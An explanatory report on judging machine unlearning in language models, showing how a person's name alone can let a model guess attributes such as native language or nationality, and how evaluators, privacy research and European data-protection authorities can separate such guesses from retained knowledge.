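# Telling a guess from a name apart from retained knowledge when judging machine unlearning

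## What unlearning removes and what a name still suggests

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model that has already learned from it. For a large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, the chosen data might be a copyrighted novel, instructions for making a weapon, or whatever the text contained about one private person. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that machine-learning researchers often extend the article to the trained model itself, a reading that remains open to debate.

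What a model learns about a person is spread across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so an engineer cannot look up a record of that person and delete it. The company could remove the person's documents from the training text and train a new model, but this is often too expensive for the largest models, and the company would have to do it again for the next request. Unlearning methods therefore usually alter the existing model.

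The original model is the model before unlearning, which has learned the facts in question. The forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Unlearning turns the original model into the unlearned model. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) credits Cao and Yang (2015) with the ideal of a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Training from scratch on the retain set alone produces such a model by definition. This report uses the term reference model for what researchers call the retrained model or the "gold standard".

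The training data *D* contain a forget set *F* and a retain set *R* = *D* ∖ *F*. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data rarely produce exactly the same model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define exact unlearning as requiring the distribution of models that unlearning could produce to match the distribution that retraining on *R* could produce. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to a stated tolerance. Evaluators mostly see a model's answers and not its parameters, so the definition by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, is easier for them to use. They write *p*₀ for the answer probabilities of the original model, *p*\* for those of the reference model and *p*ᵤ for those of the unlearned model, and define the task as minimizing the distance between *p*ᵤ and *p*\*. Under this definition, if the reference model would get a question right, the unlearned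 model should get it right too.

Practical methods approach this target indirectly. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual recipe, which adjusts the parameters to minimise a forgetting loss on the forget set plus λ times a retention loss on everything else, where λ sets the balance. The simplest forgetting loss, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. The recipe does not use the reference model's answers, so the method can stop short of *p*\* or overshoot it. When the request concerns a person, the same paper requires the method to remove what the model knows about that person and leave its knowledge of everyone else intact, including every other man called Jean.

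Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should be judged against the reference model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the reference model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. It proposes instead that the model should no longer memorise the content in question and should keep the rest. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for work that uses retraining as its standard. They consider a request such as "forget Stephen King" underspecified, since it could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. When retraining is too expensive, they ask researchers to use the best available substitute and state clearly what it approximates. That advice seems right for questions about a person. Even without a second frontier model, we can ask what a model would answer about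 someone it had never read about, and for some questions the person's name largely settles the answer.

Even a real reference model can output information that was in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who retrains a model without one individual's data but keeps the data of similar individuals. A user gives the model the individual's address and demographic details and asks about their health. The model combines those details with what it learned from the similar people and produces a sensitive answer that may be correct. A personal name can work the same way, though it is a much less obvious clue.

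### A quiz about two French actors

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, illustrate the problem with a quiz. Someone who claims to know many facts is asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais and correctly answers "French." But Jean is a typical French name, so the questioner next asks about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor whose surname sounds Italian. The person answers "Italian." They have scored 50%, but the questioner now has good reason to doubt that they knew the first answer either.

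The quiz-taker stands for BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in sentences. The smaller version of BERT gave these two answers. For three more French-speaking actors, it answered Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane). Five hand-picked names cannot show how often this happens, but apart from the puzzling Albanian, each answer is a reasonable guess about a stranger with that name.

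The dispute behind the quiz was about what counts as knowledge. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) had tested BERT on fill-in-the-blank facts and found its recall remarkably competitive with that of systems built for the purpose. Poerner and colleagues replied that on such a test the correct answer and the best guess from the name tend to coincide, so a good score could come from memory, from reasoning about names, or from both. (They went on to build a harder version without the questions that a name gives away.)

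Later work found the same ambiguity in other models. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) note that a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know where Lindgren was born or may only assume that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born there. They re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to the language model GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. For 510 of them, the model's answer probably rested on shortcuts. This is not a count of name-based guesses, because the filters used to identify these answers also covered other cues, such as an answer that already appears in the question, and detected only that a shortcut was available.

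Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, searched the Wikipedia text used to train a multilingual version of BERT for the facts the model got right. For some correct answers, the subject and object never appeared together in that text. Many of these facts were easy to infer, such as that the native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean. The search matched strings, so it would have missed a fact that Wikipedia expressed in other words, but it seems more likely that the model guessed the language from the Korean name. Newer systems can also make such guesses. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, found large language models better than older specialised methods at guessing nationality from a name, and Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, reports up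 to 84.7% accuracy on ethnicity in samples of American voters.

### Putting a number on a guess

A name-based guess is an answer drawn from what people with similar names tend to be, not from facts about the person. If 80 of every 100 men with names like Jean Morel speak French as their first language, "French" is the obvious guess for a Jean Morel you know nothing else about.

A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, but a user sees only one answer. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* lists the larger BERT model's scores for the native language of the Indian actor Mammootty, which is Malayalam. If the scores are natural logarithms, the model gave Malayalam about 82%, Tamil about 12%, and Telugu, English and Hindi under 1% each. These scores alone don't show whether BERT had learned something about Mammootty or was guessing from a South Indian name.

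To tell a guess from retained knowledge, an evaluator needs a second list for comparison. This list, the name-only baseline, contains the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers when it is given only the person's name. Suppose that for the invented Jean Morel, with only four languages to choose from, the baseline is French 80%, Italian 10%, Spanish 5% and English 5%.

Evaluators can compare probabilities in bits. One bit is a factor of two, so an answer whose probability rises from 40% to 80% has gained one bit. Bits also measure how surprising it is when an answer turns out to be true. If the answer had probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 2 bits at 25%.

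Entropy is the average surprise over a whole list of answers, and so a measure of how uncertain the list is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Four equally likely languages give 2 bits of uncertainty, the most possible with four answers. Jean Morel's baseline gives 0.80 × 0.32 + 0.10 × 3.32 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.32, or about 1.02 bits, so his name alone removes roughly half of the uncertainty.

### Two ways to misjudge a correct answer

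Suppose a developer has run an unlearning method on everything a model learned about Jean Marais, and the model still answers "French" when asked about him. An evaluator can mistake a guess from his name for retained knowledge, or dismiss retained knowledge as a guess.

One error is to mistake a guess for retained knowledge. The evaluator expected ignorance, saw the right answer and recorded a failure, although a model that had never read about Marais would have given the same answer. Many common measures make this mistake more likely because they count any drop in correct answers as progress. Yoon and colleagues object that a lower score is not always better, because a retrained model may still give partly correct or reasonable answers, while a model that refuses every question scores close to zero and resembles the retrained model less.

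The opposite error is to dismiss a retained fact as a guess. Because Jean is a French name, the evaluator attributes the answer "French" to the name and passes a model that still retains the fact. Such a model might give French a probability of 99% when the name alone justifies 80%, but an evaluator who checks only the top answer would miss the difference.

How easily the second error goes unnoticed depends on the name. Suppose the name alone gives French a probability of 80% for Marais and 10% for Ceccaldi (these figures are illustrative, not measured). An unlearned model that gives French 99% for Marais is only 0.31 bits above the baseline, and even complete certainty would add no more than 0.32. The same 99% for Ceccaldi is 3.3 bits above the baseline, which the name can't explain. Counter-typical people, whose true attribute differs from what their name suggests, are therefore much better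 test cases. A correct answer about Marais is weak evidence both for and against retained knowledge.

Both errors can do harm. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied forget sets that do not match what a model has memorised. When the forget set left out memorised information, the model still leaked it. When the set included things the model had never learned, trying to remove them disturbed the parameters and made the model worse at other tasks. Although the study concerned the choice of forget set rather than the evaluation afterwards, similar harms plausibly apply there. An evaluator who excuses a retained fact as a guess leaves a person exposed. One who mistakes a guess for a retained fact may send the developer back to remove knowledge the model does not have, and the only thing left to damage is the model's general knowledge of names.

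Answering correctly well above the baseline rate does not prove that the method failed. The same fact may appear in documents that nobody asked to remove, in which case, as Yoon and colleagues observe, the reference model would have learned it too. The baseline separates guesses from knowledge but does not identify where the knowledge came from.

### A floor under accuracy, a ceiling on uncertainty

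A name sets a floor for only one of the two quantities involved.

Suppose that 80 of 100 people with names like Jean Morel speak French as their first language. An original model that has learned all their biographies answers all 100 questions about first language correctly. A reference model that was not trained on the biographies answers "French" every time and gets 80 right. Choosing randomly among four languages would get 25. Perfect forgetting should therefore lower the score to about 80, and an evaluator who requires a score of 25 will fail a method that meets the definition. This score of 80 is the floor, the lowest accuracy to expect over a group of people if forgetting is complete and nothing else has changed.

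Because a name still suggests a language, forgetting alone can make a model only so uncertain. The original model gives the right language a probability of 99%, so its entropy on each question is about 0.1 bits. As it forgets the biographies, the entropy rises to at most 1.02 bits, when the model has only the name to go on. An unlearned model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers and reaches 2 bits has lost more than the biographies. Either training pushed it away from the guess the name suggests, or the procedure damaged what it knew about names.

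One limit can change without the other. If the model's associations are out of date and only 60 of the 100 speak French, the floor drops to 60 while the ceiling stays at 1.02 bits, because entropy depends on the model's probabilities and not on whether its guesses are right. In a group made up entirely of people like Ceccaldi, a reference model that always follows the name scores zero, well below chance. Some names give little indication of language. Inoshita's example is "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and the English-speaking countries. If a name left all four languages equally likely, the floor would be 25% and the ceiling would be the full 2 bits.

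How much a model can guess from a name depends on the question. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) tests unlearning on 1,000 invented actors and film directors, so no model could have seen their biographies before; the earlier TOFU benchmark did the same with invented authors. The FAME software gave each person a name that suits the language of the biography and a birthplace from a list of cities in the matching country. A model that has never seen the biography of one of the Italian actors can still guess with some confidence that the actor was born in Italy, but the name gives it hardly any clue to the city, so the floor is high for the country and close to chance for the city.

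## Why guesses from names survive unlearning

A language model learns to connect the name Jean with France by reading about many people named Jean. Training on a text that says one Jean grew up speaking French adjusts the parameters so that "French" becomes a likelier answer for anyone with that name. The link builds up from many such adjustments, nearly all from documents about people other than the one who later asks to be forgotten.

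Suppose the training text covers 10,000 people with names like Jean Morel, and 8,000 of them speak French as their first language. A model that learned only these proportions would give French a probability of 80%. If the developer removes the text about one French speaker and retrains, the probability becomes 7,999 out of 9,999, or 79.998%. The retrained model makes practically the same guess about him as before, without having been trained on any text about him. Real models don't count people like this, but the reasoning holds as long as the forget set covers only a small share of the people with similar names.

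Sometimes the forget set covers a larger share of the people with a name. If only five people in the text had the name and four of them spoke French, removing one of the four would lower the probability of French from 80% to 75%. A forget set full of people from one small country could have a similar effect. But models can also learn from parts of names, such as Inoshita's example of the ending "-ovich", which is typical of Slavic languages. Someone with a unique surname may still have a familiar ending or a common first name, so the guess can survive even when the forget set contains everyone with that surname.

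The guess is less certain to survive approximate unlearning, which alters the existing model. Each forgetting step makes "French" less likely after "Jean Marais", and it may also weaken the link between "Jean" and "French" for other people with that name, because the same parameters affect answers about them. The retention loss counteracts this by training on the other Jeans, who are still in the retain set, which makes French answers more likely again. How well this works presumably depends on whether the developer's sample of retained text includes enough people with similar names. Gradient ascent without a retention loss lacks this correction and could destroy the guess along with the fact.

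### How well models guess nationality

In the first of two studies from January 2026, Inoshita compared GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, with six classifiers trained to predict nationality from names. The data covered 75,345 names in Latin letters from 99 nationalities, with 500 to 800 names for each. The classifiers learned from 60,277 of these names, and Inoshita tested all the systems on 7,534 others.

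GPT-4.1-mini chose the right nationality 75.9% of the time when given only a name and the list of nationalities, compared with about 1% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 77.6% with prompts to review its first answer and fell to 70.9% with prompts to reason step by step.

The best trained classifier, a simple statistical method that used only sequences of one to four characters, reached 48.1%. This is lower than GPT-4.1-mini's score but in one way more informative, because it shows that spelling alone was enough to pick the right nationality out of 99 almost half the time. GPT-4.1-mini's score is harder to interpret because the names belong to real people, and its training data may have included text about some of them.

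The second study, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), makes this concern more pressing. It used the same model and data but first asked the model to recall well-known people with "this exact name or a very similar name". One prompt asked for up to four famous people in general, and another for up to four athletes and entertainers. The most common nationality among them became the answer. When the model recalled nobody, as happened for 17–18% of names, it guessed directly. This method reached 81.7% accuracy. In a separate comparison, removing the recall step reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 75.0%.

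Inoshita concludes that language models are more reliable at recalling particular people than at applying abstract rules about names. This fits the idea that a guess from a name comes from other people's data. If the model can recall eight people with similar names, removing one will seldom change the majority.

But the procedure may also lead the model to recall the person it is asked about. Santokh Singh Matharu is Kenyan, and GPT-4.1-mini guessed "Indian" when asked directly. With the recall step it answered "Kenyan", which is hard to explain from the name alone. The results of both studies therefore probably overstate how well the model could guess a stranger's nationality, and 76% and 82% are probably too high as estimates of the accuracy of pure guessing.

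The table shows the ten most common confusions when the model answered directly, and how often each occurred with the recall step.

| True nationality → model's answer | Answering directly | With recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| English → British | 67 | 53 |
| Tamil → Indian | 60 | 66 |
| Welsh → British | 46 | 43 |
| Uruguayan → Argentine | 29 | 13 or fewer |
| Belarusian → Russian | 25 | 16 |
| Cuban → Mexican | 24 | 13 or fewer |
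| Jamaican → American | 24 | 14 |
| Taiwanese → Chinese | 22 | 15 |
| Australian → American | 22 | 16 |
| Paraguayan → Argentine | 22 | 13 or fewer |

Some of these are hardly mistakes, since English and Welsh people are British. In most of the others, the model chose a larger country where people have similar names. An unlearned model that calls a Uruguayan "Argentine" is probably guessing, but a correct answer of "Uruguayan" is harder to explain as a guess. The spelling of a name hardly distinguishes Uruguayans from Argentines, yet that confusion became much rarer with the recall step, which again suggests that the model recognised some of the individuals.

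A wrong guess at nationality can still fall in the right region. When answering directly, GPT-4.1-mini gave the wrong nationality for 1,831 names, but 788 of those answers (43%) were in the correct region, out of 14 world regions. Including the correct nationalities, its answers fell in the right region for 86.2% of all names. (The first paper's discussion mistakenly gives 86.2% as the share among wrong answers.) When asked for the region itself, the model was right only 71.5% of the time, perhaps because it lacked the study's definitions of the regions. The apparent strength of a name-based guess therefore depends partly on how the evaluator asks for it.

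### Correct answers without a source

In their multilingual BERT study, Zhao and colleagues look for facts that were never in the training text, which is the situation unlearning is meant to imitate.

They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank statements in 53 languages and sorted the correct answers that they could not trace to any Wikipedia passage into three groups. In the first group, the subject and the answer shared some wording, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega." In the second, the form of a name suggested the answer, which they call a naming cue. The third group held facts that were hard to infer from the names, and these were their best evidence that the model had carried knowledge from one language to another.

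The naming-cue group covers statements about a person's native language, working language, citizenship or religion, and about the country where a place is. The model correctly gave French as the native language of Jean-Baptiste Say, Italy as the country of Giovanni Lista and Islam as the religion of Abdolkarim Soroush. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can make such predictions by simple deduction, without having stored the fact.

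Some answers in the naming-cue group may be knowledge from elsewhere, because the researchers assigned facts to the group by the type of statement and did not test whether the model had used the name. One of their Albanian examples states that Andrew Jackson's native language was English, which a model trained on Wikipedia in many languages could easily have learned from an English article. Their English examples include Hamidou Benmassoud, whose native language the model correctly gave as French, although his name sounds Arabic.

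### Separating recall from shortcuts

Saynova and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented people. Their method, PRISM, builds test sets that separate four situations in which a language model completes a sentence. In generic language modelling, the next word is not a fact, as when the model continues a story. In guesswork, the model gives the right kind of answer, but the answer is not stable. GPT-2 XL, for example, gave "Ohio" as the origin of Joseph Clay, who came from Philadelphia. In heuristics recall, the model answers consistently because of a superficial cue. In exact fact recall, the model retrieves a fact it has memorised.

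Three criteria separate these situations:

1. **Fact completion:** the answer must be of the right type, such as a place when the sentence asks for a birthplace.
2. **Confidence:** the answer must be among the model's three most likely answers for at least five different wordings of the sentence.
3. **No reliance on heuristics:** the answer must come from memory and have no obvious shortcut. The researchers used Wikipedia page views as a rough sign of whether a model had memorised facts about someone, and filters to detect shortcuts, including a person-name filter from Poerner and colleagues.

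For heuristics recall, the researchers generated names that sounded German, Korean, Russian, French or Japanese, among others, and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata. GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the country of citizenship of Hirashima Hideyoshi, one of the invented people. Since the training data contained no biography of him, the answer was a guess based on the name alone.

A model can also guess from the wording of a sentence. GPT-2 XL assigned Canadian citizenship to Balo Windhair, an invented person, because it tends to complete that sentence with "Canada" whoever the subject is. Saynova and colleagues found 510 suspect answers among 1,209 supposedly known facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues (2022) created and used to study how models store facts. The wording of the sentence could explain 335 of the 510 answers, the person's name 155, and both cues 20.

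The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 facts it could check, or 85%. (The paper gives 92.5%, which does not match its own counts.) Those 175 are a small share of the full 1,209 facts, but most of the 1,209 did not concern people. For this older model, at least, a name offered a possible shortcut to most of the facts about people that could be checked.

### Where a name-based guess forms

A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) of a prompt through a stack of layers. If the model retrieves a memorised fact at one layer and token but forms a guess at a different layer or token, an unlearning method might remove the fact but not the guess.

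In causal tracing, researchers run the model once normally and once with noise added to the subject's name, which makes the original answer less likely. They then restore the internal values from the normal run, one place at a time. The places that matter most are those where this recovers most of the answer's probability.

Using this method on the 1,209 CounterFact facts, Meng and colleagues concluded that models retrieve facts in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, such as the end of "Marais" in a question about Jean Marais. When Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 examples of each situation separately in GPT-2 XL, only exact fact recall showed a clear peak there, and heuristics recall had no decisive location. When they mixed exact recall, heuristics recall and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the peak appeared again, even though two thirds of the examples came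 from situations that did not show it separately. Earlier conclusions about how models retrieve facts may therefore apply only to facts the models had memorised. Two versions of Llama 2, a later model from Meta, gave essentially the same results.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers blocked the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, from drawing directly on the subject's name. This reduced the answer's probability by up to about 80% for exact recall but made little difference for heuristics recall. They also inspected which answer the internal values already favoured at each layer, and concluded that heuristic answers seem to form at the last token itself.

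That conclusion is less secure for names than for heuristics as a whole, because heuristics also include answers that depend only on the wording of the sentence. When the researchers looked at name-based answers separately, blocking the name lowered their probability slightly. The small size of the drop is puzzling, since a guess from a name must use the name somehow. Perhaps the information reached the last token through the words in between, which the block did not cut off. Saynova and colleagues say that explaining these small effects requires deeper analysis. Their causal tracing suggests that name-based answers rely less on the last token than answers based on the wording do.

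These tracing results suggest that an edit aimed only at the middle layers where the model retrieves memorised facts could leave the guess largely intact. The model would lose what it had read about Jean Marais but still guess "French" from his name. Saynova and colleagues did not edit or unlearn anything, so this inference is untested.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Hase and colleagues (2023) showed that the place where tracing locates a fact need not be the best place to edit it. The end of the subject's name also mattered more for heuristic answers than for ordinary text, so recall and guessing may share some mechanisms. Finally, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 are old models, and the pattern may differ in newer ones.

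These internal differences separate guesses from retained knowledge only imperfectly. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise the four situations from the tracing results, and it was right 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, however, it classified 28 of 250 heuristic answers as exact recall and 52 of 250 exact-recall answers as heuristics. An evaluator makes the same two kinds of error when judging a correct answer without looking inside the model. The test may also have been easier than judging an unlearned model. Its heuristic examples concerned invented subjects and its exact-recall examples concerned well-known ones, so the network could have learned partly to detect unfamiliar names. In an unlearned model, the name may still be familiar even though the facts are gone.

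### What erasing the guess would cost

A developer could decide that an unlearned model must never answer "French" for Jean Marais, and keep training it until the name Jean no longer suggests any language. This would mainly damage the model's answers about other people named Jean.

Given 100 people with names like Jean Morel whom it has never read about, the model would now name the right language for about 25 instead of 80. It would lose almost one bit of information about each of these people, none of whom requested unlearning. It would also become less like the reference model, which would still guess French.

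The loss might extend to people the model has read about. A name can help when the model has learned little about someone or when a question only weakly prompts recall. The high share of suspect facts about people in CounterFact suggests that GPT-2 XL may have relied on names for many answers that researchers had credited to memory. It is unclear how many of these answers would disappear, because the filter shows only that the model could have guessed them from the names.

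Erasing the link would help some people, such as a Jean who speaks Italian. The name-only baseline gives the true answer for him a probability of only 10%, and erasing the link would raise it to 25%. Saynova and colleagues also cite Ladhak and colleagues (2023), who found that associations with names led models to write false statements in summaries. A developer may have good reason to weaken such guesses for everyone, but a request to forget one man is a poor reason to do so, because it would change the model's general behaviour, with good and bad effects for millions of people.

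The developer could instead try to suppress the answer only for the exact name "Jean Marais". This would do less harm if it worked, but the model's answers about anyone else with that name would be worse than a simple guess. The change may also be hard to confine to one name, because what the model has learned about "Jean" comes from everyone with that first name.

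## Deciding whether a correct guess counts as a leak

A reference model that had never read about Jean Marais would still answer "French" when asked for his native language. An evaluator has to decide whether such an answer counts as a leak before measuring anything.

On one view, a model leaks only what it learned from the person's own data, so a correct guess from the name does not count, because anyone who knows the name could make the same guess. On the other view, the guess can count because of the harm it can do. A confident, correct statement about someone's religion or ethnicity can harm them whether the model read it in a biography or inferred it from a surname.

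Privacy researchers had this argument about hospital records and census statistics before large language models became common. There, too, a program can fill in a missing fact about one person from facts about similar people.

### Inference with and without the model

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows part of someone's record and uses a model trained on the full record to work out the rest. The attacker might know a patient's age and hospital but not their ethnicity. Imputation is the same task without access to that model. Statisticians have long used it to predict missing survey answers from the answers people did give.

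Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, point out that earlier reports of successful attacks had not separated what the model leaked from what could be inferred from the known attributes. If *v* is what the attacker knows and *t* is the missing attribute, imputation picks the value of *t* with the highest probability Pr[*t* | *v*]. When *v* is only a name, the name-only baseline is a model's estimate of these probabilities. An evaluator who treats every correct answer about Marais as retained knowledge makes the same mistake as the earlier studies.

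The researchers built two datasets. One held 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the other held 1,676,013 records from a 2019 survey by the US Census Bureau. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, or whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year.

They first tested how well two published attacks could guess gender and race or ethnicity. In three of the four tests, both attacks were less accurate than always giving the most common answer.

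In the main experiments, the attacker had to find the Hispanic patients (about 28% of the total) or the Asian survey respondents (about 6%) among 10,000 people from the training data. The score was the share of the attacker's 100 most confident choices that were correct. The attacker had 50, 500 or 5,000 complete records of other people to learn from.

With black-box access, the attacker could submit records and see the model's confidence in its predictions. White-box access also let the attacker look inside the network, and the researchers used the ten neurons whose activity best matched the attribute. The table gives average scores over five runs. The attacks in the last two columns combine the model's signals with imputation.

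| Data | Attacker's own records | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital | 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Hospital | 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| Hospital | 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Census | 5,000 | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Census | 500 | 25% | 27% | 85% |
| Census | 50 | 55% | 60% | 73% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made almost no difference. On the hospital data, the best white-box attack scored two points higher than imputation, which is within the margin of error. Jayaraman and Evans write that imputation outperformed the best black-box and white-box attacks, but it is fairer to call this a tie. Without imputation, the black-box attack did no better than picking hospital patients at random.

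White-box access did help an attacker who had few records. With only 50 records from the hospital data, an attacker using imputation did worse than random choice, while one using the white-box attack was right half the time. White-box access also helped somewhat when the attacker's records were unrepresentative. An attacker with 5,000 records from the hospitals with the fewest patients, where only about a fifth of patients were Hispanic, was right 44% of the time using imputation and 52% using the best white-box attack.

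Even this advantage does not seem to have depended on the victims' own records. Jayaraman and Evans identified an average of 38.6 Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack picked out with high confidence but imputation would have classed as non-Hispanic. They then removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model, which is the process exact unlearning is meant to imitate. Removal did not protect most of them. On average, 23.4 were still vulnerable, and 10.8 patients who had been safe before became vulnerable. Some of this turnover would probably have happened without the removal, because training is partly random.

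Language models may still leak information about individuals. They can memorise a sentence about a named person, whereas a small network that predicts surgical procedures is unlikely to store one patient's ethnicity. The comparison with imputation still applies to language models.

That comparison depends on the quality of the data used for imputation. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) found that when those data did not closely match the target group, imputation was likely to do worse than attacks on the model, especially in the most vulnerable groups. A name-only baseline drawn from the wrong population could therefore make an ordinary guess look like retained knowledge.

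### The argument from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of an analysis hardly depends on any one person's data. A procedure *M* provides it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the result. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance δ. Differential privacy limits the influence of everyone's data in advance, while unlearning tries to remove that influence afterwards for the people who ask.

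In 2021 this guarantee became the subject of a public dispute about guesses from names. The US Census Bureau planned to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues tested the planned system by predicting the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. They found the predictions about as accurate with the protected data as with 2010 census data, and concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

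In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) called it a serious mistake to treat statistical inference as a privacy violation. Their example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers had established the link before he was born. To say otherwise, they argue, would "define science to be a privacy attack". Similarly, a prediction of someone's ethnicity from their surname and address reflects a pattern in the population, and it changes if they move or change their name.

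Whether a correct guess counts as a leak depends largely on which two situations we compare. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) criticises the traditional comparison of what an observer knows about someone before and after a data release, because it treats everything the observer learns as a privacy violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. We can avoid this problem by comparing a release that uses the person's data with one that doesn't.

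Differential privacy assumes that learning about one record from other records that follow the same distribution is no violation. Critics reply that this assumption decides a moral question by definition. Han and Wang argue in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that such an inference, if accurate, could disclose private information.

Jayaraman and Evans take a middle position. If the population pattern is public, they see no added risk in releasing a model that has learned it. But often the pattern isn't public, and then the model may let an attacker infer things they otherwise couldn't. They cite an earlier argument by Graham Cormode that such an inference about a person is a privacy risk whether or not that person was in the training data.

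Their own experiment shows that differential privacy does little about this. They trained new models with ε = 1 and repeated the white-box attack without adding imputation. Of its 100 most confident choices on the hospital data, 49% were correct for people in the training data and 48% for people outside it. The figures for the census data were 88% and 89%. Differential privacy limits the difference between people inside and outside the data, and that difference was negligible, but the attack remained about as accurate as before.

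The defence that anyone could make the same guess from a name depends on how many people know what the name suggests. Most Europeans know that Jean is a French name, so they learn little from a model that guesses "French". Far fewer people can infer religion or ethnic group from a surname used in a country they have never visited, and a language model lets anyone try. A user can then learn something new about a person from the model's guess, even though the model learned nothing from that person's data.

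### How European authorities treat inferred statements

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition does not require the information to be true. The European Data Protection Board, which works to have national authorities apply the regulation consistently, addressed AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion observes that people may be able to extract from a model personal data that are "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred)". A statement about an identifiable person can therefore be personal data even if the model inferred it incorrectly.

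The opinion also explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put the model itself outside the regulation. There must be an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Tests against attribute inference attacks can be part of the evidence, but passing them shows only that the model resists the attacks tested.

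It is unclear how this test applies to a guess from a name. Jean Marais is identifiable, and "French" is information about him. But the test concerns people whose data trained the model, and after a perfect removal he would no longer be one of them. The test's wording could support judging an answer either by its source or by its effect.

The blog post *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) reproduces theses, apparently from the data protection authority in Hamburg, that the model itself contains no personal data. According to these theses, people cannot exercise their rights against the model, but they can demand access, correction or erasure for an AI system's inputs and outputs. The EDPB is more cautious and holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. On either view, data protection law can apply to a model's answer about a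 named person.

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) proposes that, for erasure requests, personal data in a model should mean any association between a person, a property and a value that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it through inference. Read broadly, this definition would include the association between Marais, native language and French even if the model guessed French from the name alone. But Staufer also wants developers to find out which facts a model has memorised before they remove anything, which is hard to do without separating memories from guesses.

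Wrong guesses raise another legal issue, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT (EDPB, 2024). The taskforce warned in its interim report of May 2024 that users are likely to take the chatbot's statements about individuals as fact, whether or not they are accurate (Hummel, 2024, *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*). It also found that OpenAI's efforts to be transparent about this were helpful but not enough to meet the accuracy principle (Silicon Republic, 2024, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*).

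The accuracy principle matters most for counter-typical people. After a perfect removal, a model that used to give Daniel Ceccaldi's native language correctly is likely to answer "Italian". The developer has done what Ceccaldi asked, but the model now makes a false statement about him. Telling users that an answer is a guess would reduce the harm. The law firm William Fry reports in its summary, *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, that the taskforce expects users to be properly informed that the output is probabilistic. But the taskforce's verdict on OpenAI suggests that such a notice may not be enough.

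### Reporting removal and exposure separately

The people concerned seem to make finer distinctions than either view allows. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports two user studies with 458 participants in total. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could predict 11 of 50 personal features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy. Participants wanted control over what the model associated with them, but did not regard every output as a privacy violation. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a model is likely to have read little about most everyday people.

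An evaluator can use both views, because removal and exposure can each be measured. Removal means that the model no longer uses what it learned from the person's data. Exposure is what a user can learn about the person by asking the model, whatever the source of the answer. An evaluation should report the two results separately.

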